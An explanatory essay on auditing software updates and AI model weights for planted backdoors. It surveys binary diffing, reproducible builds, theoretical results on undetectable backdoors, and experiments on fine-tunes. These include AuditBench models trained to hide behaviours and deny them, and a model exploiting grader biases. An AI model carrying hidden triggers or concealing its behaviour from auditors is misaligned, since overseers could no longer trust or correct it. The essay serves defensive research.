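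Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) have since compared the binaries of XZ 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*. Their system runs a diffing tool, then has a language model describe each added, removed or modified function and rate how sensitive its behaviour is, for instance whether it uses the network or overwrites files. The tool listed 79 functions. Both models tested, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, rated the backdoor's functions among the five most sensitive. GPT-5 called them atypical for the library and judged the update malicious, but GPT-5 mini judged it benign when working from its own descriptions. The backdoor had been public for over a year by then, so the models' training data may have included accounts of it.

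### What a reproducible build proves

The obvious check against a SolarWinds-style attack is to compile the source again somewhere else and compare the results. The files usually differ even when nobody has tampered with the software, because of incidental details such as the date in the file's header. Developers who want reproducible builds remove these differences, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Independent parties can then each compile the program and check that their file matches the one the vendor distributes.

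If several people independently build a program from the same source code and their results match the distributed file exactly, the file came from that source code and nobody tampered with the build, unless the same attacker corrupted everyone's build tools. The analyst doesn't have to match functions or read any code, and a difference of one bit is enough to signal possible tampering. A second build of SolarWinds' Orion software on an uncompromised machine would have exposed the altered files. But Orion's source code is secret, so SolarWinds would have had to do the second build itself or give the code to someone it trusted.

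Matching builds are not evidence that the source code is free of backdoors. At Juniper the intruder had changed the source, so every independent build would have contained the new $Q$. With XZ, everyone who started from the published archive would have built the same backdoor, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* points out. The paper proposes that distributions build directly from repositories, or that the creation of the archives be made reproducible too. Either would have forced the XZ attacker to put the missing line in the repository, where anyone could have read it, though someone would still have had to recognise its purpose.

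### Automated searches for planted code

Programmers and security companies can't read every update, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) compares what two versions of a program do. Its tool, LILY, needs the source code. It runs the new version on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. LILY raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of system calls that is unusual for the new version and the old version does not produce that combination on the same input. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms, because an update may well add new behaviour for good reasons.

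LILY was tested on 13 open-source programs, with a mixture of real and invented backdoors. It flagged 90% of runs on single changes that contained a backdoor and 83% of runs on whole releases that did. It also wrongly flagged 0.2% of runs on clean changes and 4.3% of runs on clean releases. It caught every backdoor in at least one of 20 runs. In one real case from 2011, attackers replaced the official release of vsFTPd, a file transfer program, with a backdoored one. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines, and LILY narrowed these down to seven.

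LILY was not tested on XZ and might have struggled to detect it. LILY can detect a backdoor only if it runs, and the XZ backdoor was protected by a cryptographic check that random inputs are very unlikely to pass. Even in ordinary updates, the generated inputs reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. LILY would probably have missed the Juniper constant too, because the firewall could make the same system calls with a different $Q$.

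Udeshi and colleagues tested their system, which needs only the binaries, on updates to six open-source programs. For each of 98 pairs of successive versions, they made one clean update and three containing different malware. At its best, the system caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The 98% figure depends heavily on the proportion of malicious updates, which was three quarters in this test. Together, the two figures imply false alarms on about 4% of the clean updates. If one update in a thousand were malicious, the system would raise about 40 false alarms per thousand updates and miss the malicious one about a third of the time.

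In BinaryAudit, a test from the software company Quesma, AI agents look for backdoors in compiled programs without an earlier version to compare. An AI agent is a language model that can run tools and decide its next step from the results. For the test, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them without function names, and gave the agents free reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. The backdoors were simple enough for a skilled analyst to find without much trouble.

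In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 44%. On clean binaries, the models raised a false alarm 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use, since most software is clean. In one false alarm, Gemini 3 Pro described code that would run an attacker's commands, but the program contained no such code.

A later table, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows lower false-alarm rates. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. The test has only 33 tasks, so these rates are rough. The newest model in the table is GPT-5.4, and models from late 2026 may do considerably better.

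The agents lacked earlier versions of the programs, which could have helped in one of the failures. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command hidden in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the commands came from. If it had been able to compare the previous version, it could have seen that the code was new. That might not have been conclusive, but it would have ruled out the model's explanation.

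### From patch to attack

The methods that help a defender check an update also help an attacker find out what it repairs. Defenders and attackers were in this race well before language models. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month, and Coppens and colleagues call the period that follows "Exploit Wednesday", when attackers target anyone who has not yet installed them. Attackers took longer with Ivanti, about a month, but that flaw was hard to exploit.

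Vendors could slow attackers down by making successive binaries differ on purpose. When Coppens and colleagues did this with their four patches, an analyst had roughly a hundred times as much code to read. But even at the milder of two settings, the programs ran 20 to 39% slower and the updates were at least 27 times as large. The added differences would also hinder customers who compare versions to check on the vendor.

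AI could shorten the interval by working out what a change is for, which diffing tools leave to the analyst. Udeshi and colleagues automate this step and acknowledge that attackers could use the same method. Grabowski and colleagues report that a year before their test, models could not reliably operate Ghidra, one of the standard tools for this work.

It is harder to tell how much AI-assisted patch analysis has already helped attackers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that attackers got into its customers' systems mostly through weak passwords and configuration mistakes in the first half of 2025, but increasingly through unpatched flaws in other companies' software in the second half. Faster analysis of patches would produce such a shift, but so would a few unusually serious flaws, and there were at least two that autumn and winter. Isolating the effect of AI would require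 the dates of many patches and of the first attacks on the flaws they fixed, from before and after attackers had AI tools for analysing patches.

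## How far model weights resemble compiled code

How much model auditors can borrow from binary analysts depends on how similar weights are to compiled code. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the two are very similar. In Olah's comparison, the weights are the compiled program, the network's architecture is the processor that runs it, and the activations are the program's memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation space, is a variable, meaning a piece of memory that stands for one thing.

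The best argument for the analogy is that weights, like code, are a finite description of what a system does on every input. Nobody can test a model on every prompt, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Programs also have far too many possible inputs to test, yet reverse engineers manage to understand them by studying the code. A model may have hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah points out that operating systems are very large too, and people can often work them out eventually. If this argument is right, an auditor could in principle find a backdoor in the weights without guessing its trigger.

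Olah thinks reverse engineering a neural network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The analogy also has a gap, which Olah describes in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Training goes directly from an objective to the weights, with nothing in between like the source code that a decompiler tries to recover from a compiled program.

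### Lining up the two versions

Much of the work in binary diffing goes into matching functions, and an auditor with a fine-tune and its base model can skip it. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but normally leaves their layout alone, so the number in row 17, column 302 of a given matrix has the same place in both models. The auditor can subtract one matrix from the other:

$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

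Models are easier to compare than programs in that no compiler has rearranged anything between the two versions and there are no fingerprints to compute.

Subtraction works because the two models share a training history. Without one, it means little, since different weights can compute the same function. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and two neurons, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

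$$y = 3\max(0,\,x) + 5\max(0,\,-x)$$

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases has input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 3 and 5. If the neurons are swapped, the input weights become −1 and 1 and the output weights become 5 and 3. Every weight has changed by 2, but the network computes the same function. Doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight also leaves the function unchanged. Two developers who train the same architecture from different random starting points therefore can't expect to get the same arrangement of weights.

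An auditor might then want to know whether two networks with different weights compute the same function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an efficient method can check this for ReLU networks, which are made of neurons like those above, if they have one hidden layer, but that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. An input on which two networks disagree quickly proves that they differ, but computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method can confirm, in every case, that two networks agree on all inputs. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also finds the problem hard for networks with three layers.

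Whether two neural networks behave identically is decidable in theory, unlike the same question for programs in general. This makes little difference to an auditor in practice, because identical behaviour can be confirmed for large models only in special cases. The simplest is when every weight is the same, which a file comparison will show.

### How much changes

The update that Dullien and Rolles analysed changed 8 of 1,655 functions. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that changed in published language models by subtracting the weights before a round of training from those after it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% unchanged.

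The reinforcement learning figures look promising for an auditor partly because of how developers store the weights. All the models in the study use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has low precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a single update to a weight $w$ disappears in rounding if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.002. Reinforcement learning usually makes very small updates, so many of them leave the stored weight unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a count designed around the format's precision, puts the share of unchanged weights at 36 to 92% for reinforcement learning, and typically 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

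Even if 96% of the weights stay the same, a model with seven billion weights has 280 million changed ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in nearly every matrix, at similar densities, so an auditor can't make a short list of altered parts the way BinDiff can for compiled programs.

LoRA is a partial exception. It can change every number in a matrix, but if its thin matrix $B$ has 16 columns, the change has a rank of at most 16, meaning that 16 independent directions are enough to describe it. The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had more than 99% of the highest possible rank, so they have no such compact description. A LoRA add-on is therefore closer to a patch than a reinforcement learning update is, even though it may change more weights.

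The amount of change in a model's weights isn't much of a warning sign in itself, because a harmless fine-tune can alter as many weights as a malicious one. With compiled code, by contrast, an analyst would be suspicious if an update advertised as a fix for one fault altered forty functions.

### What a single change means

A processor's manual defines what each instruction does. An analyst who sees that a patch has reversed a jump therefore knows that the program now takes the other branch, and can read the code on both branches to find out what follows.

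A weight has a defined effect too, but only an arithmetic one: it multiplies one activation and adds the result to another. If a weight has gone from 0.0131 to 0.0127, the auditor learns nothing until they know what those two activations represent. Olah makes this point and argues that the same is true of programs, since `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Reverse engineers also have to work out what a program's variables represent.

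Programs are easier to reverse engineer than models, partly because of how they use memory. Most bytes hold a single thing, because this suits programmers and is often efficient for the hardware. Some neurons similarly respond to one recognisable property of the input, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. Olah regards polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle, though researchers disagree about how common they are. Programs and models also differ in how their behaviour changes. One changed instruction can decide what a program does, whereas a change in a model's behaviour usually comes from many small weight changes acting together.

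An analyst who has found the changed function can often say what the patch does, for example that the function now rejects names longer than 64 characters. An auditor who subtracts one set of weights from another usually gets only a hint, perhaps that the largest changes are in certain layers or that they make certain words more likely. The auditor then has to run the model to find out whether the hint means anything.

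### What no detector can do for programs

The advantage of readable instructions has limits. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect others by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself, and shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus.

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) argues by contradiction that no procedure can always correctly decide whether a program is a virus. If such a procedure, D, existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D's answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong. Cohen applies the same argument to deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Two versions of a program could each run the equivalence procedure on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, and otherwise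 they behave identically, so the result is wrong in both cases.

*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, mentions a small flaw in the virus argument. If the detector D is itself a virus, then a program that contains D is one too, and there is no contradiction. Cohen later gave a proof based on the halting problem instead. The paper also covers a result closer to backdoors, that no tool can find all trigger-activated behaviour in all programs.

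These theorems are about perfect tools, and a tool that sometimes errs or gives no answer can still be useful. The program MineSweeper looks for triggers in malware by working out which conditions lead down each path through the code. It found the trigger in every real sample its developers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes. Cohen accepted that for any given virus there is a scheme that can detect it, but added that no single scheme can detect every virus.

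### Thompson's compiler

Cohen's viruses are visible in their own code, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed its C compiler to add a password he knew whenever it compiled the login program. Because anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, he also made the compiler recognise its own source and reinsert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After building this compiler once, he could delete the changes from the source, and every later version would still contain them.

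Comparing successive versions of a compiler does little to expose a self-copying backdoor like Thompson's, because every version contains it. A model auditor has the same problem when the base model is already compromised. According to David A. Wheeler's web page on the subject, Thompson's colleagues did notice that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which was the result of a bug. They experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, and Thompson isn't sure they ever realised it was a backdoor.

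Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), develops a test for such compilers from an idea of Henry Spencer's. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s$ its source code, and $T$ an unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, where $A$ is supposed to have compiled itself, the tester compiles $s$ twice:

$$A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s)$$

and checks whether $A_2$ is identical to $A$. $A_1$ will normally be a different file from $A$, because $T$ generates different instructions. But $A_1$ and an honest $A$ come from the same source and so should do the same job, which means that they should produce the same file when they compile $s$. If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, $A_1$ doesn't, because $T$ had no reason to insert it. $A_2$ is then clean and differs from $A$.

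The test requires a compiler that produces the same output every time. $T$ doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as nothing hidden in it affects the test. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, ran the test on three operating systems and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but notes that all three runs used versions of the same compiler, GCC, so they were not very independent.

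A reproducible build shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and training program. Even if a second party could repeat the training exactly and get the same weights, the data might still contain poisoned examples.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 theorem that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors in a model that no efficient test can detect. The paper's own results show that, for certain kinds of task, a defender can provably remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it first.

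A defender may also find it easier to judge one input than a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, study this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The game uses functions that output only yes or no, from a fixed class such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ and how often each input occurs.
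2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from those inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$P\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender wins by telling which.

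The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other inputs, but never sees the other function. A random guess is right half the time. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original, leaving the defender no basis for a decision.

How well the defender can do depends on how hard the class is to learn from examples. The usual measure is the VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

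$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Surprisingly, this makes a rarer backdoor easier to catch.

This is because a rare exception is hard to learn from examples. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs and uses them to predict a normal function's output on the given input. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the result differs from the suspect function's output on the given input, they report a trigger. Suppose $d$ is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each vote can then use 200,000 samples, with at most a one in five chance that any of them falls on an input where the two functions differ. With enough votes, the defender's risk of losing is provably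 at most about 0.15%.

This method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a real model. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that an efficient defender does barely better than guessing.

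Christiano and colleagues also found an intermediate case, in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. The defender only has to count the questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $1/2^k$ of them reach any given leaf that is $k$ questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 questions or more. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to single them out with many questions, so the defender can detect the trigger by its long path. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. It resembles a binary analyst's work more closely than anything else in their paper, but they give few other examples of mechanistic defences.

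### What the theorems imply for real models

The positive theorem assumes a random trigger, but real attackers choose theirs. The researchers who built the sleeper agents chose the deployment tag and the year 2024 as triggers, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those models. Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in a model that becomes deceptive in ordinary training, where the trigger would be whatever lets the model detect that it is no longer in training. That trigger isn't random either, and they worry that a new model trained to imitate the old one could become deceptive in the same way.

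The negative theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in its proof. But trained networks are already hard to read without deliberate scrambling, so the researchers still take obfuscation seriously as a practical problem. They see some hope in training records. A defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger in their construction, and knowing how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

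The defender in the game also has no reference model. A defender who had the original function could run both functions on the given input and see whether their outputs differed. Real auditors with a clean base model have a harder task, because a fine-tune differs from its base on many harmless inputs and the auditors aren't given the trigger.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples cannot achieve cryptographic hardness. Most published backdoors for language models are installed this way. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on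 four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The defender in this proof starts with inputs already labelled as triggering or harmless, which an auditor usually lacks. The result concerns reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor, which Kaneko distinguishes from noticing that a backdoor exists or finding a single trigger.

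## Experiments that compare the weights of two models

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tune gives an auditor many large matrices, 224 in the layers of Llama-2-7B. The individual numbers are no easier to interpret than the original weights, so most published methods break each difference matrix into simpler parts and analyse only the strongest.

### Splitting a difference into parts

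A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. For an incoming list $a$, the fine-tune computes $W'a$ where the base model computes $Wa$, so fine-tuning has added $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites the difference matrix as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

Each part has an input pattern $v_i$, a strength $\sigma_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. It multiplies the amount of the pattern in the input by the strength, then adds that much of the output direction. The patterns and directions all have length 1, and the strongest part comes first.

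A very small difference matrix will do as an example:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second column is zero, so only the first number of the input matters, and the input pattern is (1, 0). The strength is the length of the first column, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. Dividing the column by 5 gives the output direction, (0.6, 0.8). The input (2, 7) contains 2 times the pattern, so the change adds $2 \times 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)$ to the output.

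One part describes this matrix completely, so its rank is 1. A LoRA add-on of rank 16 has at most 16 parts.

There is some reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest parts of the weight change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) works through a simplified case in which training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single input. The total change then has only one part, and its input pattern is that input. Training a backdoor also repeats the trigger many times. But much harmless fine-tuning is repetitive too, for example when it teaches a fixed answer format, so a strong part may come from that instead.

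### Watching for the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. One is the last matrix of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other is the last matrix of the block that processes each position separately. For each matrix, they take the difference between the two models' weights and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer.

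Next they run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations and record, for every direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations at any token. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. If a later input goes outside the recorded range on any direction, they flag it and widen the range. After $n-1$ normal inputs, the next normal input has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

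The backdoored models in the tests were all versions of Llama-2-7B, trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine groups, the method flagged 93 to 100% of triggered prompts by the end of the model's reply. It raised false alarms on 0.2 to 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

The paper's introduction gives 93 to 100% for all nine groups, but its results table has 67% for the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to two of the trigger words. Because these are common in ordinary conversations, they say, the recorded range already included the model's reaction to them. They retrained the model with three unusual triggers and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the reply began rose from 27 to 53%, but the share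 flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67 to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

The results also depended on the data used to train the test models. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on poorer data and often wrote incoherent text. For backdoors that need two trigger words together, the detection rate by the end of the reply averaged 56% with those models and 100% after the researchers retrained them on better data. An attacker would probably also want a coherent model, but a method this sensitive to the training data could do worse on backdoors that somebody else planted.

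Access to the base model clearly helped. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. The subtraction requires the two sets of weights to be aligned. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could disrupt that alignment, although the difference from the base would then be conspicuously large.

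The method raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. This suits a company that runs the model and can refuse the request, but an auditor wants to know about the backdoor before release.

### What the directions revealed about released models

To audit three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through them. They took directions from the difference in weights between each model and its base, and for each direction they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise ten from each end in at most ten words.

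Emoji came up in 26 of the summaries for Qwen, but in only one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Half of Qwen's replies contained one, compared with 26% of OLMo's and 6% of Llama's. As far as the researchers know, nobody had documented this habit of Qwen's. Summaries for all three models also mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of the examples the researchers sampled from it did concern Midjourney.

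However, the method missed subjects that were more common. Political content made up 2 to 4% of the sampled OLMo data, but no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. The summaries can also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were Chinese political texts, but the short summary said only that the texts broke off mid-sentence.

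*Watch the Weights* states that this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger. A post about the method, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, adds that it is coarse-grained and can't handle superposition. SVD always produces output directions at right angles to each other, but a network doesn't have to store what it has learned that way.

### Keeping only the strongest part

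An auditor can also add part of the difference in weights to the base model and question the resulting model. This doesn't require a collection of conversations that contains the trigger. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests this method on the 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training has taught it to deny the behaviour when asked.

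The method keeps only the strongest part of each difference matrix and adds it to the base model. The post describing the experiment, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, suggests that the hidden behaviour might account for the strongest part and the training to deny it for weaker ones. Discarding the weaker parts would then leave a model that has the behaviour and admits it. The post acknowledges that this is speculative, since nothing in theory forces training to separate the two.

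The difference matrices do have a suitable shape. Stable rank measures how many parts really matter:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with strengths 5 and 1 has a stable rank of $26/25 = 1.04$, so its first part makes up nearly all of it. In the AuditBench model that the post examines most closely, most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2.

The researchers gave each reduced model 15 prompts inviting it to confess to unusual habits. GPT-5 used the replies to propose ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. One test model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With the whole weight difference in place, it replied with generalities about hedging. With only the strongest part of the difference, it wrote that it might be too agreeable towards users who claim certain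 professional credentials, and suggested posing as an AI researcher to check.

Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The success rate was 85 to 98% for the half of the models that had learned it from documents describing it. For the other half, which had learned it from example conversations, the rate was 18 to 38%, about the same as for simpler methods. A model trained on conversations may behave in a certain way without being able to describe it, in which case removing its denial can't make it confess. Even before the training in denial, only 10.5% of the models trained on conversations confessed, compared with 59% of those trained on documents.

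Ten guesses are generous, since even a successful audit may leave nine wrong leads to follow up. All 56 models also had something to find, so the test cannot measure how often the method raises false alarms. Each of them had only one behaviour, whereas another test model was trained to exploit 52 different biases in an automated grader. On that model, the strongest part alone revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of them.

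The ICML paper's companion method, adversarial decoding, needs no access to the weights. It compares the scores that the fine-tune and a reference model give each possible next token, and exaggerates the differences. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.01% and the fine-tune gives it 1%, the token will rarely appear in the fine-tune's ordinary replies. But it is a hundred times more likely than in the reference, so exaggerating the difference can make it appear.

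According to the paper, this works about as well as keeping the strongest part. It can also use a reference with a safety prompt instead of the base model. But the auditor still needs the token scores, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning to train a LoRA add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. They make thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes, attach the same add-on to each, and train only the add-on until the combined model describes the change correctly. An auditor can then attach the add-on to an unfamiliar fine-tuned model with the same base model.

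For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small LoRA differences. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the prompt began with a sentence containing a secret three-digit code. They trained the add-on on 4,660 of these differences and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

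On Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, the add-on scored 4.76 on average. The fine-tune scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the add-on, and guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing did about as well as the add-on only when the researchers put the trigger before each of the 20 questions. The add-on also worked on larger LoRA differences and to some extent on full fine-tunes, although its training had included neither.

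All the triggers in the training set had the same form, so the add-on may simply have learned to imitate the code sentence inside the model, which sets off the hidden behaviour, and then to name whatever topic results. If so, it would be of little use against any other kind of trigger. Goel and colleagues also tested an invisible character as the trigger, and the scores were still 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with it at a random position. Imitating the code sentence should not have worked there, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, the hidden behaviour was still a favourite topic, and they tested only one new kind of trigger.

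The method failed when the kind of behaviour changed. A second add-on, trained to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic add-on scored 1.25 on headlines. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small, uniform training sets and expect more varied ones to help. For now, an auditor has to guess what kind of change to look for.

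The method also could not recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. In an explanation they describe as partly speculative, they compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but much harder to find the input that makes it do so.

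### Detectors for LoRA files

A LoRA file is already a weight difference, so researchers don't have to subtract one model's weights from another's. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA files. Several groups have built detectors that classify a file as clean or backdoored from its weights alone.

An early experiment, *PEFTGuard* (2024), feeds the multiplied-out weight changes to a neural network trained on labelled examples. On Llama-2-7B files, the network was right 98 to 100% of the time for the kinds of attack it had trained on.

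In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each file to 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in a single layer. The statistics include the strength of the matrix's strongest part and how evenly strength is spread over its parts. For each of three model families, they fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 backdoored files. The classifier correctly labelled all the new files it was tested on, 50 of each kind per family.

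In some cases, words from the attacker's intended output could be identified from the weights. For one matrix in a Llama model, the researchers ranked words by how strongly the matrix's strongest output direction promotes them. A word from the intended output typically ranked about fifth when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but almost never made the top 20 when only 1% were.

A detector with a perfect score on 50 clean files could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms on a site the size of Hugging Face. The test files also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training files, which an auditor can't count on. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three kinds of attack and tested them on a fourth. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored file above a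 random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger type left out of training | Pitzalis and colleagues | *PEFTGuard* | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The test conditions somewhat favoured the new detector. Pitzalis and colleagues limited *PEFTGuard* to 24 hours of training because of its heavy computing demands. They tested a version of the 20-number detector that used only five numbers, and their files contained just two of the four attention matrices. The new detector computes similar statistics separately for many small sections of each layer. In a broader test with more varied files, it scored only 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack.

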